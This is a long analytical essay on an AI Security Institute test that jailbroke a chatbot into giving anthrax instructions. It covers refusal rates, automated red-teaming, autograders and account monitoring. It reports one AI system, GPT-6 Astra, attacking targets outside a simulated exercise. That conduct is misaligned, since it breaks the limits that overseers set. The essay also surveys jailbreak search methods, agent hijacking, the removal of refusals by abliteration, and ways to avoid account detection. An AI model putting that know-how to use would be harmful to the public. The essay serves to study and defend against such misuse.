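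Since then OpenAI has published another measure, the share of jailbreak attempts in a fixed collection that a model refuses. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 per cent of the attempts in its cyber collection, up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol nevertheless withstood FAR.AI's attack, probably because FAR.AI attacked the whole service, including the classifiers, whereas OpenAI was measuring the model's trained refusals. OpenAI presumably also chose difficult attempts for its collection.

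A refusal rate is useful for comparing versions of a model, as long as the collection stays the same. It is less useful for predicting what a determined attacker will achieve, because attackers aren't confined to the collection, and at 91.5 per cent about one attempt in twelve still gets past the refusals. The percentage also doesn't show whether that attempt then gets past the classifiers or works again.

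### Why the number of prompts does not measure difficulty

The only quantity in the newspaper's account of the anthrax test is "thousands" of prompts. That count depends at least as much on the software that sent the prompts as on the safeguard, so it gives readers little reason to be reassured that the chatbot refused for so long or alarmed that it eventually answered.

FAR.AI's results show how large this effect can be. Against Grok 4.5, about 6 per cent of the random candidates were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77 per cent of those the expert chose. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the shares were about 2 and 46 per cent. Each model's safeguards were the same for both sets of candidates. On average, an attacker choosing at random would have needed 12 times as many candidates as the expert for Grok, and about 26 times as many for Gemini. So if an attack took thousands of prompts, we can't tell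 from that number alone whether the safeguard was strong or the search was inefficient.

Several thousand prompts is not a large number for automated testing. In the first stage of FAR.AI's test, each model faced 60,000 prompts (1,500 candidate jailbreaks with 40 requests each), and no universal jailbreak was found for two of the four models. The number of prompts also doesn't show how long an attack takes. A program that sends ten prompts a second can send 5,000 in less than nine minutes, but one that waits half a minute for each reply needs more than 40 hours.

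The number also doesn't show whether the anthrax answer was luck. When FAR.AI simply repeated the 72 biology requests, three of the four models gave no forbidden answer in 720 attempts each, so asking again is evidently a poor way to get one. But a model that failed on average once in 1,000 attempts would have about an even chance of passing a test of that size, and would probably fail several times in 5,000 prompts.

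More informative figures would be how often the successful prompt works again, how many other harmful requests the same method unlocks, and how many hours of skilled work went into finding it.

### Whether safeguards that always break are worth having

A sceptic may say that measuring a safeguard's strength matters little. On this view, if the institute breaks every system it tests, safeguards only delay attackers, and companies that advertise them give false reassurance.

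A safeguard can be useful even if it only delays an attacker. Manufacturers sell safes rated to withstand a skilled burglar with good tools for just 15 or 30 minutes. Many people who might misuse a chatbot have neither the institute's skills nor its patience, and a safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break will stop most of them. But a safe's rating is useful mainly because a guard or an alarm may bring someone in that time. Similarly, a seven-hour delay is most useful to a chatbot company that is monitoring the account.

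The institute replies that strong safeguards on the most capable and widely used systems can provide a longer delay by postponing when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and easy to get. It accepts that safeguards won't prevent all misuse, because the cost of building a model with any given ability keeps falling and sooner or later someone will offer that ability without protection. The Trends Report calls the delay an "adaptation buffer", during which governments can strengthen their rules, defenders can put the same abilities to good use, and society can become more resilient.

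I think this answers the sceptic, but the buffer may be short. It lasts only until an equally capable system without effective safeguards is available, most likely an open-weight model. Anyone can download such a model's trained parameters, remove the refusals cheaply and switch off any classifier, and the developer can't repair the copies. The Trends Report put open models four to eight months behind the best closed ones in general ability. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute measured the gap in cyber skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Biology may be different, and the buffer can begin before a model acquires the ability if defenders foresee the ability. Even so, the buffer lasts only months, and few governments can draft and enforce a new law in that time.

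Closed models can end the buffer sooner. An attacker whom one company's chatbot refuses can try another's, so for any ability that all the leading models share, the weakest model sets the length of the delay. By FAR.AI's figures, chemical and cyber requests faced almost no delay in July, at least from someone with the right tools. The institute's reply is much stronger for biology, where all four models withstood the prepared attacks.

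It also depends on somebody using the time. The institute lists what could happen during the buffer but gives no evidence that any of it is happening, or that four to eight months are enough. The reply also applies only to new abilities. If an older open-weight model already gives the same answer about anthrax, the unnamed chatbot's refusal doesn't delay anyone, however many prompts it takes to overcome.

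## What automation adds to red-teaming

The four experts apparently questioned the chatbot themselves at first, then turned to software when the chatbot kept refusing to answer. Whether someone else could get a similar answer depends partly on what the software contributed.

In automated red-teaming, software writes, sends or scores the test prompts. A red-teaming program can write new prompts as it goes, choose them based on earlier replies, and continue for thousands of rounds. A person can also change course after each reply but sends few prompts. A fixed benchmark also runs on software, but it gives every system the same prepared list of prompts and reports a score.

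Not every program does all this. According to *GreyZone* (2026), a paper on testing AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user), a single attempt by a red-teaming service may be one message or a series that adapts to earlier replies. FAR.AI's leaderboard test used the same prepared attacks on every model, which made it close to a benchmark.

### How language models began testing each other

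Red-teamers used to write their test questions themselves or pay other people to write them. One such collection from 2021 held 2,598 questions for opening a conversation. A year later, in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) used a language model to write half a million. The team, mostly from DeepMind, wanted to know when a chatbot would say something offensive. The chatbot answered the questions, and a classifier trained to recognise offensive language scored the answers. About 3.7 per cent of the questions drew an offensive reply, a total of 18,444.

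They then trained the question-writing model further, rewarding it whenever the chatbot's reply was offensive. The most successful version got an offensive reply more than 40 per cent of the time, but 78 per cent of its questions contained the same word. It had repeatedly exploited one weak spot. This remains a problem with automated searches, because a program rewarded only for success will repeat whatever works. Its high success rate may come from a single fault while others go unnoticed.

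The generated questions were also less often offensive themselves than the ones people had written. The share was 36 per cent for the human questions, 2.3 per cent for the untrained model's and at most 19 per cent for the trained models'. People tended to provoke the chatbot, while the models more often got an offensive reply to an inoffensive question. Perez and colleagues therefore recommended using their method alongside manual testing.

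### What companies and evaluators use it for

AI companies now routinely use automated red-teaming during development. OpenAI says it improved GPT-5.6's safeguards using universal jailbreaks found through "intensive automated red-teaming". Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing (regression testing), then attacked the model with its newest internal red-teaming software.

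Testers need to rerun old prompts after every update because a new version can be less likely to refuse requests that earlier versions refused, as the early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra was in SecureBio's test. Retyping hundreds of prompts is tedious, and people would probably make mistakes. Software can rerun them overnight with exactly the same text each time.

That consistency also makes it possible to compare models. In July 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5 cooperated with misuse less than any other model it had tested in its automated behavioural audit. The AI Security Institute made a similar comparison in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), using language models to simulate an entire cybersecurity exercise, including its computers and companies. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5 did.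 The institute had switched off Astra's cyber classifiers, so the result applies to the model alone, not the whole product.

Automation also widens coverage. A team of four has limited time and can think of only so many ways to ask a question. A program can work through hundreds of subjects, in several languages and many phrasings, if somebody has told it what to look for.

### Why volume matters

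The simplest advantage of software is that it can repeat an attempt many times with almost no extra effort. Suppose, for illustration, that each attempt to get a forbidden answer has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and that the attempts are independent. The chance that 3,000 attempts all fail is 0.999^3,000, or about 5 per cent, so the chance of at least one success is about 95 per cent. In general, if each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

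| Chance of success per attempt | 10 attempts | 300 attempts | 3,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 95% | almost 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1% | 26% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.1% | 3% | 26% |

Someone who gave up after ten attempts would probably conclude that all three safeguards were sound. The table also shows that an attacker can cancel out a tenfold improvement in a safeguard by sending ten times as many prompts, unless someone notices and stops them.

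Repeated attempts can account for much of a jailbreak's apparent success. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) put 160 supposedly harmful questions to Llama 2, an old open-weight model from Meta, 50 times each, without a jailbreak but with settings that made its replies more varied. The model answered 83 per cent of the questions at least once. In the earlier study that supplied the questions, asking once worked for 31 per cent, and the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88 per cent with about 50 tries. The two studies used different graders, so the percentages aren't strictly comparable, but the jailbreak seems to have added little to what repeated asking achieved.

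Most of today's leading models are much less vulnerable to simple repetition, as FAR.AI found with plain biology requests. If the unnamed chatbot was similar, the institute's software probably had to do more than repeat a request.

### Why real attempts are not independent

The formula assumes that all attempts have the same chance of success and are independent of each other, which isn't true of real prompts. For example, two chatbots might each give a forbidden answer once in 1,000 attempts on average. The first has that chance with every prompt, while the second always answers one prompt in 1,000 and never answers the others. Sending 3,000 unrelated prompts gives an attacker a 95 per cent chance of at least one forbidden answer from either chatbot. Sending a single prompt 3,000 times still gives a 95 per cent chance with the first chatbot, but only 0.1 per cent with the second.

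Most automated searches fall between these extremes. Their prompts are variations on a limited number of ideas, and when an idea fails, most of its variations fail too. So 3,000 prompts built on ten ideas may count as far fewer independent attempts.

The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has measured how repetition affects a related kind of attack, in which someone hides instructions in an email or file that an AI agent will read. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reports that attacks aimed at five harmful tasks succeeded 57 per cent of the time on average, rising to 80 per cent when each attack was tried 25 times. If every attempt had had an independent 57 per cent chance, the chance of all 25 failing would have been less than one in a billion. Evidently some attacks had a good chance on every attempt, while others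 had almost none even when repeated.

A program that uses each reply to improve its next prompt may have a much better chance on attempt 3,000 than on the first. The formula can overestimate or underestimate an attack's chance of success, depending on how the program searches. Without knowing how the institute's program searched, nobody can work out the chatbot's failure rate from "thousands" of prompts.

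### What a long run of failures tells the defender

The company can use the same calculation. If an attack succeeded once in 1,000 times, 3,000 independent attempts would all fail only about 5 per cent of the time. So a tester who sees 3,000 failures in a row can say with 95 per cent confidence that the success rate for that kind of prompt is below about 1 in 1,000. As a rule of thumb, the upper limit on the success rate is three divided by the number of failures.

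The result applies only to that kind of prompt, not to attacks the tester never tried. CAISI and red-teamers from the UK institute showed how much this can matter when they tested an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a simulated office. The strongest known attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. The team then developed new attacks for this model and tried them on tasks it had set aside, where the best succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in three other simulated settings, for which the team had not designed them. A developer who had rerun only the known attacks would have greatly underestimated how vulnerable the agent was.

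A limit of 1 in 1,000 may also be too high for a popular service. If people made a million such attempts, nearly a thousand could still succeed against a model just within the limit. To lower the limit to 1 in a million by this method, a tester would need three million failed attempts in a row.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to get round this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimated how likely each test prompt was to produce a harmful reply, even when it had not yet produced one, instead of assuming one value of p for all prompts. Much of the risk often came from the few prompts with the highest probabilities. The researchers measured how quickly those top probabilities rose as they added more prompts, and extrapolated the trend to much larger sets. When they used 900 prompts to predict the risk from 90,000, 86 per cent of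 their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

A factor of ten is a wide margin, but without a forecast a company may have only a small test that found no failures. The bigger weakness is that Jones and colleagues assumed attackers would send more prompts of the same kind and not adapt to the replies. The developer of the office agent would not have learned about the new attacks from a forecast made on that assumption.

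Testers also have to decide when to stop a test. In 2026 AISI released optstop, a free program that keeps a test running while its results are uncertain and ends it once they are precise enough. This can save a good deal of computing compared with running every test for the same length of time.

### Reading ten thousand replies

Sending the prompts is easier than finding the harmful replies. Checking 10,000 replies at a minute each would take one person about four working weeks, so testers often give the job to another language model, called an automated grader or autograder.

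Even a very accurate grader can be misleading when harmful replies are rare. Suppose, in another invented example, that 5 of 10,000 replies are harmful. The grader catches all 5 but wrongly flags about 20 others. It has judged 99.8 per cent of the replies correctly, yet only about one in five of the replies it flagged is harmful.

False alarms hardly matter to a red team that wants to show a failure is possible, because its members can read 25 replies in half an hour and discard the ones flagged by mistake. But a company that published the flagged share as its failure rate would report 0.25 per cent when the true rate was 0.05 per cent. Chouldechova and colleagues draw this distinction between red-teaming as an "existence proof" and red-teaming as measurement. The anthrax demonstration was an existence proof, since one forbidden answer is enough to show that the safeguard can fail. False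 alarms would have caused little trouble there, because a long list with steps looks nothing like "I'm sorry I can't help with that."

Grading errors can also make equally safe systems look different. The share of replies that a grader flags is, on average,

(share of harmful replies caught × true rate) + (share of harmless replies wrongly flagged × (1 − true rate)).

In one example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both fail half the time, and the grader correctly grades about 80 per cent of each system's replies. But it makes different kinds of mistake on the two, so one appears to fail 46 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent. The grader's overall accuracy would not reveal this difference in its mistakes.

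Missed replies weaken the defender's calculation too. If a grader misses one harmful reply in three, as FAR.AI's did in the biology sample, 3,000 attempts that appear to fail support an upper limit on the attack success rate of about 1 in 670 instead of 1 in 1,000.

These calculations are useful only if the testers have first defined a harmful reply. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten prompts about politics that an earlier study had classed as violations of OpenAI's policy. They judged that answering would clearly break the policy for only one prompt, and that seven were borderline and two were harmless.

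### The institute's work on automated graders

The AI Security Institute has used automated grading for years. In 2024 it wrote that software could do most of the grading in its question-and-answer tests, where replies were typically 100 to 400 words long. It added that a full assessment of a system would always need other methods as well.

Its researchers later developed a way to check the graders themselves, described in *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). The method is meant to separate a grader's consistent bias from random disagreement with a human expert. It treats each score as the combined result of several influences, such as who graded the reply, which model wrote it and how long it is, and estimates the size of each with a range of uncertainty. If the automated grader is reliably stricter than the expert, testers can adjust its instructions or allow for the difference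 when they read the scores.

In the researchers' main example, an expert and an automated grader each score the same 100 answers from 1 to 10, and the grader is consistently harsher. The scores are simulated, so they show how the method works but don't measure how good the institute's own graders are.

AISI's *LLM judges on trial*, a summary for general readers, lists some biases that other studies have found. Graders tend to give higher scores to longer replies, certain styles and keywords, and text from models in their own family. The bias toward length is a particular concern for weapons questions, because long, confident instructions could score well even if the biology were wrong. The institute advises testing a grader on the specific task before relying on it.

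Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) are more favourable towards automated graders in *Judge Reliability Harness*, a paper on a testing tool from the research organisation RAND. They note that automated graders can come close to the level of agreement between human graders, and that a simple grader with a written marking scheme often does as well as more complicated ones. They also list reliability problems, including sensitivity to the wording of the grader's instructions.

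### How people and software compare

The largest direct comparison comes from Crucible, a free site where people try to break specially built AI systems, for instance by getting them to reveal a secret. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 214,271 attempts by 1,674 people on 30 of the site's challenges. The site can check automatically whether someone has found the secret, so its results don't depend on a fallible grader.

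People who used automation solved 69.5 per cent of the challenges they tried it on, compared with 47.6 per cent for those working by hand. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts and manual ones 8. Fewer than 2 per cent of all attempts succeeded, so persistence mattered a lot. But when people succeeded by hand they were quicker, taking a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automation.

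These figures don't prove that automation caused the whole difference. People have little reason to write a program for a puzzle they can solve in two minutes, so the easy puzzles were solved by hand, which helps explain why manual work looks so fast. Those who did write programs may also have been more skilled or more determined than the rest. The automated category included people who combined the two approaches. They solved 63.1 per cent, while those who used only automation solved 76.9 per cent. The researchers recommend combining the two, with people devising the approach and software trying out its variations. That is sensible advice, but their success rates don't support it. Dreadnode, which runs Crucible and employs the researchers, also offers automated red-teaming, so it has an interest in the result.

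In FAR.AI's 2026 test, the jailbreaks an experienced red-teamer chose worked far more often than random combinations. But random choice is a weak baseline for automation, and a program that learned from the replies would probably have done better.

People and programs also find different attacks. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) notes that people often miss unnatural but effective inputs that automated methods discover when they have access to a model's internals. People have also invented some strategies that automated systems did not find and that worked on many models. Both this paper and the Crucible study date from spring 2025, and the models that write automated attacks have become much more capable since. In February 2026, AISI's red team published research on an automated technique that defeated deployed defences, but The New York Times does not say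 whether the anthrax demonstration used it.

### What people still do better

Someone still has to decide what an automated test should look for. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 38 manual and 190 automated red-teaming projects and found that their instructions ranged from one line to several hundred words, and that some never defined harm. The researchers then ran 22,500 simulated attacks with the same attacking model and method, changing only the instructions. How often the attacks succeeded depended on how long the instructions were, how precisely they named the risk, and whether they included examples or definitions.

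The researchers conclude that "risk coverage is a design decision rather than a discovery". A program set up to look for offensive language won't report that a chatbot has explained how to grow a pathogen. Likewise, someone at the institute had to decide to ask about anthrax.

People are also better at recognising which failures matter. *Who Does What in AI Auditing* (2026) cites studies of red-teaming practice in which automation widened coverage but lacked the understanding of context needed to identify real-world harm. The main argument against relying on people is that manual red-teaming is slow, depends on skilled staff and is hard to expand. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies* (2026) makes these points and favours a mixture in which people direct the automated work. OpenAI runs extensive automated attacks but still tests its models on difficult requests from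 human red-teamers.

A simple program can detect that a chatbot has stopped refusing. In biology, the hardest thing to judge is whether its instructions would work, and that takes someone who has handled bacteria in a laboratory.

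## Whether an outsider could do the same unnoticed

The argument's third premise is that an outsider could get such an answer without the company noticing. Unlike the four experts, an outsider would attack without permission, probably from an account the company can watch and close.

### How a stranger differs from a tester

An outsider may have less skill, time and money than the institute's experts. Money matters least, because in FAR.AI's tests the fees for finding a jailbreak on the weaker models came to a few hundred dollars, which many people could afford. Skill and time matter more, since the institute's red team does this work professionally and still needs hours to jailbreak the best-defended systems.

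A company that has agreed to a test expects alarming prompts and has no reason to ban the testers. OpenAI has switched off some of its enforcement during the institute's work. An outsider without such an agreement runs some risk of losing the account with every failed attempt, and perhaps of being reported to the police.

How well the anthrax demonstration supports the third premise depends on what access the four experts had, which the reporters don't say. If they used ordinary accounts and the company didn't know about the test, then thousands of prompts went through before anyone stopped them, and an outsider might be able to do the same. If the company had exempted their accounts from enforcement, the demonstration is not evidence about detection either way. If the chatbot was an open-weight model running on the institute's own computers, no company could have noticed.

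### How a company watches an account

Account-level enforcement begins with software that flags suspicious exchanges and counts the flags on each account over time. When an account collects too many flags, or a few serious ones, software or a staff member reviews it. The company may then restrict the account, ask for proof of identity or ban the user.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 describes this process in some detail, though only for cyber misuse. Accounts that reach certain risk thresholds may go to automated review and, in some cases, to a human reviewer. The review covers how much harm the account's activity could do and what the user seems to intend. A dual-use request may count against a user who shows signs of malice or whose requests are escalating towards something harmful.

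Short of a ban, OpenAI may monitor the account more closely or block more of its requests. It may also cut off access to the most advanced cyber abilities, or invite the user to apply to a programme that gives verified security professionals more freedom. Many people use OpenAI's models through another firm's product, so OpenAI might see only the firm's account. Such firms can attach an identifier to each user, which lets OpenAI act against one person without blocking the others.

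OpenAI calls account-level enforcement "a coarse tool" because it can catch people who are defending computer systems as well as people attacking them. The company repeatedly says it "may" do these things, and it doesn't publish the thresholds or say how long a review takes. OpenAI also bans users who seek biological or chemical weapons, but its thresholds for those bans could be quite different, because very few people have an honest reason to ask a chatbot thousands of times how to make anthrax, while plenty have one to ask about software flaws all day.

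### Why thousands of prompts are easier to notice than one

Sending more prompts improves an attacker's chance of success, but it also improves the company's chance of noticing. Suppose a monitor flags only one in 100 of an attacker's prompts. Someone who sends one prompt will almost certainly escape notice, but someone who sends 3,000 will be flagged about 30 times.

Adding up an account's flags also protects innocent users. If the same monitor wrongly flags one in 100 harmless biology questions, a student who asks 200 will collect about two flags. A company that reviews accounts only after ten flags will nearly always catch the attacker and almost never review the student. No classifier could separate the two as well from a single message. Real flags are less regular, because a monitor that misses one prompt will probably miss others like it, but watching the whole account still has an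 advantage.

The chatbot's refusals in the anthrax demonstration were a warning sign, because each one meant that something in the system had treated the request as one it shouldn't answer. A company that counted refusals could have seen a long run of them from one source, all on the same subject, without more sophisticated detection.

But a company can notice an attack and still fail to stop it in time. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a real case similar in scale to the institute's test, though unrelated to biology. An AI laboratory sent Claude more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, to find out which would make the model reveal its hidden reasoning, which the laboratory wanted for training its own model. Claude's defences rejected the vast majority of the requests, but some succeeded, and the laboratory then used the successful techniques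 in a larger operation. Anthropic must have noticed the run at some point, since it was able to reconstruct these events, but it evidently didn't act soon enough to keep the laboratory from learning which techniques worked.

A company that catches an attacker late can't take back answers the attacker has already copied, but it can still refuse follow-up questions, which matter a good deal to anyone attempting a long project.

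### Systems that need far less effort

All this assumes that the attacker needs thousands of prompts. Many systems fail after far fewer, which leaves the company little evidence from which to detect the attack.

Cisco, an American company that sells network equipment and security products, tested 15 closed models from five companies in the spring of 2026. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared attacks that consisted of a single message with attacks that continued over several turns of a conversation. They sent every model the same 2,006 single prompts, 30,090 in all, and made 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations. Single prompts succeeded between 2 and 65 per cent of the time, depending on the model, and multi-turn attacks between 8 and 88 per cent. SiliconANGLE (2026) gives the results for some of the models:

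| Model | Company | Single message | Several turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast (non-reasoning) | xAI | 34.2% | 88.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 18.1% | 73.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 2.7% | 24.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 3.6% | 16.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Anthropic | 2.2% | 11.2% |
| Nova 2 Lite | Amazon | 34.1% | 7.9% |

If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about nine conversations on average to succeed once against Claude Opus 4.5, and barely more than one against Grok. Both figures are far below thousands of prompts.

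However, these rates cover many kinds of harmful request, and companies defend biology more heavily than most other subjects. The models also have successors now. Cisco sells protection for AI systems, so it has an interest in showing that they need it.

In July, The Wall Street Journal reported a Cisco result specifically about biological weapons. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the researchers got information on the subject from ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini within five turns. The headline also includes the claim that success rates "hit 88%", but that number matches the top of the range in the May test, so it shouldn't be read as a success rate for questions about biological weapons. "Information about biological weapons" could also cover anything from the history of a weapons programme to laboratory instructions, and only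 the instructions would be comparable to what the institute's experts reportedly obtained.

Tech Against Terrorism, a non-profit organisation in London, used even less effort. For its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT*, published in July 2026, testers put almost 2,500 English prompts to 27 models, with no follow-up. The models refused outright in 57 per cent of cases. In another 15 per cent, they opened with a refusal and then supplied the content. By the organisation's own grading, about a third of all replies gave an attacker usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. The models refused about 80 per cent of requests about explosives but only about a third in some other categories.

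By October the organisation had tested more than 130 models with hundreds of requests that a terrorist planning an attack might make. Some requests began by stating plainly that the user was a terrorist. Three in five models failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100, or if it gave even "one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject".

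Failing a model for a single harmful answer is a severe standard, but a reasonable one for a subject on which one answer may be too many. The chatbot in the anthrax demonstration would presumably fail it. The 60 per cent of models that failed therefore range from those that refuse nearly everything to those that refuse almost nothing. The sample also included models deliberately stripped of their safeguards, all of which failed. So the figure doesn't measure the chance that a chatbot chosen by an ordinary member of the public would help a terrorist.

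Still, the company has very little to notice when a person gets an answer with one message or one short conversation. Account-level enforcement works best against a long search like the institute's, so it helps least when the other safeguards are too weak to make a search necessary.

### What real users have done

On 25 July 2026 The Wall Street Journal published an investigation into people who had asked chatbots about biological weapons and poisons, according to CybersecAsia's *Investigative report reveals upgraded AI chatbot provided biological weapons instructions* (2026). Hundreds of users worldwide had asked ChatGPT such questions since the summer of 2025. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* adds that some received step-by-step guides that OpenAI employees thought a high-school biology student could follow. OpenAI suspended the accounts.

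These people's motives are mostly unknown. Some may have been curious, testing the chatbot, or writing a thriller. Digi.no's *KI-chatboter blir lurt til å gi oppskrifter på biologiske våpen* (2026), a Norwegian retelling, describes a more alarming user, who received detailed instructions for the poison ricin and then said they wanted to kill their parents. The article mentions no case of a user going on to make a weapon.

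The investigation counts against the third premise in one respect, since OpenAI noticed these users and acted. But in some cases it acted only after the chatbot had answered. A person banned at that point still has the instructions, and the police may never hear about it. Digi.no reports that no American law directly requires AI companies to notify the authorities. Nathaniel Moran, a Republican member of Congress, introduced a bill in May that would require them to report evidence of dangerous threats.

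Anthropic's report, published in September, describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research that could also have served a weapons programme. In all five, the scientists had got around controls meant to block the use of Claude in certain countries.

| Subject of the research | What happened on Claude |
|---|---|
| Altering the chikungunya virus, which mosquitoes spread | A classifier blocked the requests for help with a grant application |
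| Adaptation of bird flu to mammals | Classifiers confined the work to two of Anthropic's weakest models |
| How orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Claude Opus 5 drafted a whole grant application in about an hour |
| A collection of venom molecules, for designing new ones | The work went ahead largely unimpeded |
| Computer redesign of toxins | The work went ahead largely unimpeded |

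Anthropic banned the accounts but does not claim that any of the scientists meant harm. Such work can lead to vaccines and painkillers, and the company withheld the scientists' names partly because exposure could endanger them. It judges that Claude gave the bird flu researcher limited, mostly clerical help. It says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat that Claude has made worse.

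In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz quotes Andrew Weber, a former Pentagon official who reviewed the report before its release and called the cases "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Anthropic itself claims much less. Jacob Klein, its head of threat intelligence, told Volz that the company doesn't know whether the chikungunya research "was meant to be weaponised", but was concerned because the work was intended for a military institute.

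The cases also show how detection works in practice. In the chikungunya case, one blocked grant application led to an investigation that uncovered an unauthorised service giving dozens of life scientists access to Claude. Anthropic could not have learned that from the text of any one request. The bird flu researcher, by contrast, had exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Volume alone is a weak signal, because a busy scientist may send as many messages about ordinary work, but a long series of refused questions about anthrax is much easier to notice.

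The bans did not last either, so banning an account does not necessarily keep the user out. The operator of the unauthorised service was back within days, and the chikungunya research continued, with Claude giving editorial help on its papers. This operator was well organised and had paying customers to keep, so an isolated person might find it harder to return.

In the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter*, the biosecurity specialist David Stiefel finds it encouraging that Anthropic detected and disrupted these attempts, and concludes that the risks remain manageable. The cases show that detection can work, but not how often it does, because a company can only publish the cases it has found. The same is true of the users in The Wall Street Journal's investigation. Nobody outside the companies can say how many others asked similar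 questions without being noticed, and the companies may not know either.

The third premise therefore looks doubtful for a closed chatbot whose maker monitors its accounts, if the outsider has to search as the institute did. The company would more plausibly notice, but too late. If a chatbot drops its refusal within a few messages, an outsider could quite possibly go unnoticed.

### Models that nobody watches

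Everything so far depends on a company controlling access to the model. Hadley (2026) points out in *Guardrails Under Test* that the developer of a closed model can update, restrict or withdraw it, and can see who is using it and for what. Hadley directs Tech Against Terrorism, whose October results show what changes when the developer releases the model's parameters.

The version of an open-weight model that its developer releases can refuse dangerous requests very well. In the organisation's July test, good results did not depend on whether a model was open or closed, and the open-weight model Falcon3 was among the safest. But users can remove the refusals with a method called abliteration. *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 97 out of 100 before abliteration and about 3 after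 it. The two altered models in the July test complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests.

Users don't have to make the change themselves. In September 2026 the organisation counted more than 29,000 repositories (public folders of files) advertising uncensored or unprotected models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. Many are probably versions of the same few models, so the count is a better guide to how easy they are to find than to how many different ones exist. Hugging Face replied that it moderates content that breaks its rules, and warned that some of the organisation's proposals, which include limits on distributing altered models, could harm open research. Meta said it evaluates its models for safety and its policies forbid harmful uses.

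Someone who runs such a model on a private computer has no account to lose. No one adds up flags, because no one receives the prompts. Nor can the developer repair or recall the copy if it later finds a fault. (A company that offers an open-weight model as an online service can still monitor its own customers, so the exception applies to private copies.)

The same lack of oversight makes misuse of these models hard to measure. The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026) reports that the October study found no evidence that terrorist or extremist groups were using the models it tested, apart from one extremist chatbot. That is mildly reassuring, but people who use a model offline leave few traces. Tech Against Terrorism keeps a list of more than 30 public cases in which an AI tool assisted in terrorism, extremism or mass violence, and links them to more than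 70 deaths. The list covers at least 11 tools of all kinds, and a link to a death doesn't mean that the person would have lived if the attacker hadn't had a chatbot.

The third premise is true almost by definition for private copies of open-weight models. An outsider wouldn't need the institute's algorithm either, since a model without refusals answers the first time. If the unnamed chatbot was a model of this kind, the institute used thousands of prompts to get past refusals that a hostile user could have removed. The model's knowledge of biology and the accuracy of its answers would still limit such a user.

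## Whether the answer would help someone make a weapon

Suppose an outsider got the anthrax answer and the company never noticed. The public would be in more danger only if the answer helped that person make a weapon, which is the argument's fourth premise. The May article's word "recipe" bundles together four separate claims:

1. The chatbot complied.
2. Its answer was accurate.
3. A novice could follow it.
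4. It gave the reader more than other sources do.

The reporters' account supports the first claim but contains no evidence for the other three. Compliance alone doesn't establish those, as the AI Security Institute warns.

A chatbot that repeats the bread recipe from the back of a flour packet has complied, and its answer is accurate and easy to follow, but the reader could have got the same recipe from the packet. Accuracy also matters more to beginners than to specialists. A beginner may lose weeks to a wrong step and never find out what went wrong, while a specialist who notices the error will correct it and carry on.

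The fourth claim is about uplift. To measure it, researchers compare how two similar groups do on the same task, one with AI and one without. Without the second group, nobody can tell whether the people who succeeded needed the AI. The result holds only for the people and the task in the study. For example, AI may provide a large uplift in writing a plan but a small one in carrying it out. The anthrax demonstration had no second group trying to answer the same question with a search engine and a library.

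### The institute's own biology results

The second claim, that the answer was accurate, is at least plausible. AISI's Trends Report describes more than 280 open-ended biology questions on which people with doctorates or similar experience scored 38 per cent. The best models of 2025 scored up to 60 per cent higher, or about 61 per cent. On questions about why an experiment had gone wrong, the experts scored 44 per cent and the best models scored almost 90 per cent higher, or a little over 80 per cent. So a leading chatbot in May 2026 could probably answer many relevant biology questions, but even a model that beats the experts gets many wrong.

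The institute has also measured uplift by asking people without a scientific background to write a protocol (step-by-step laboratory instructions) for a virology procedure. Those who used leading AI models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol as those who had only the internet. The confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, runs from 2.8 to 7.9, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

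Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so 4.7 times the odds doesn't mean 4.7 times as many successes. What it does mean depends on how well the internet group did:

| Feasible protocols, internet only | Feasible protocols, with AI |
|---|---|
| 1% | about 5% |
| 10% | about 34% |
| 50% | about 82% |

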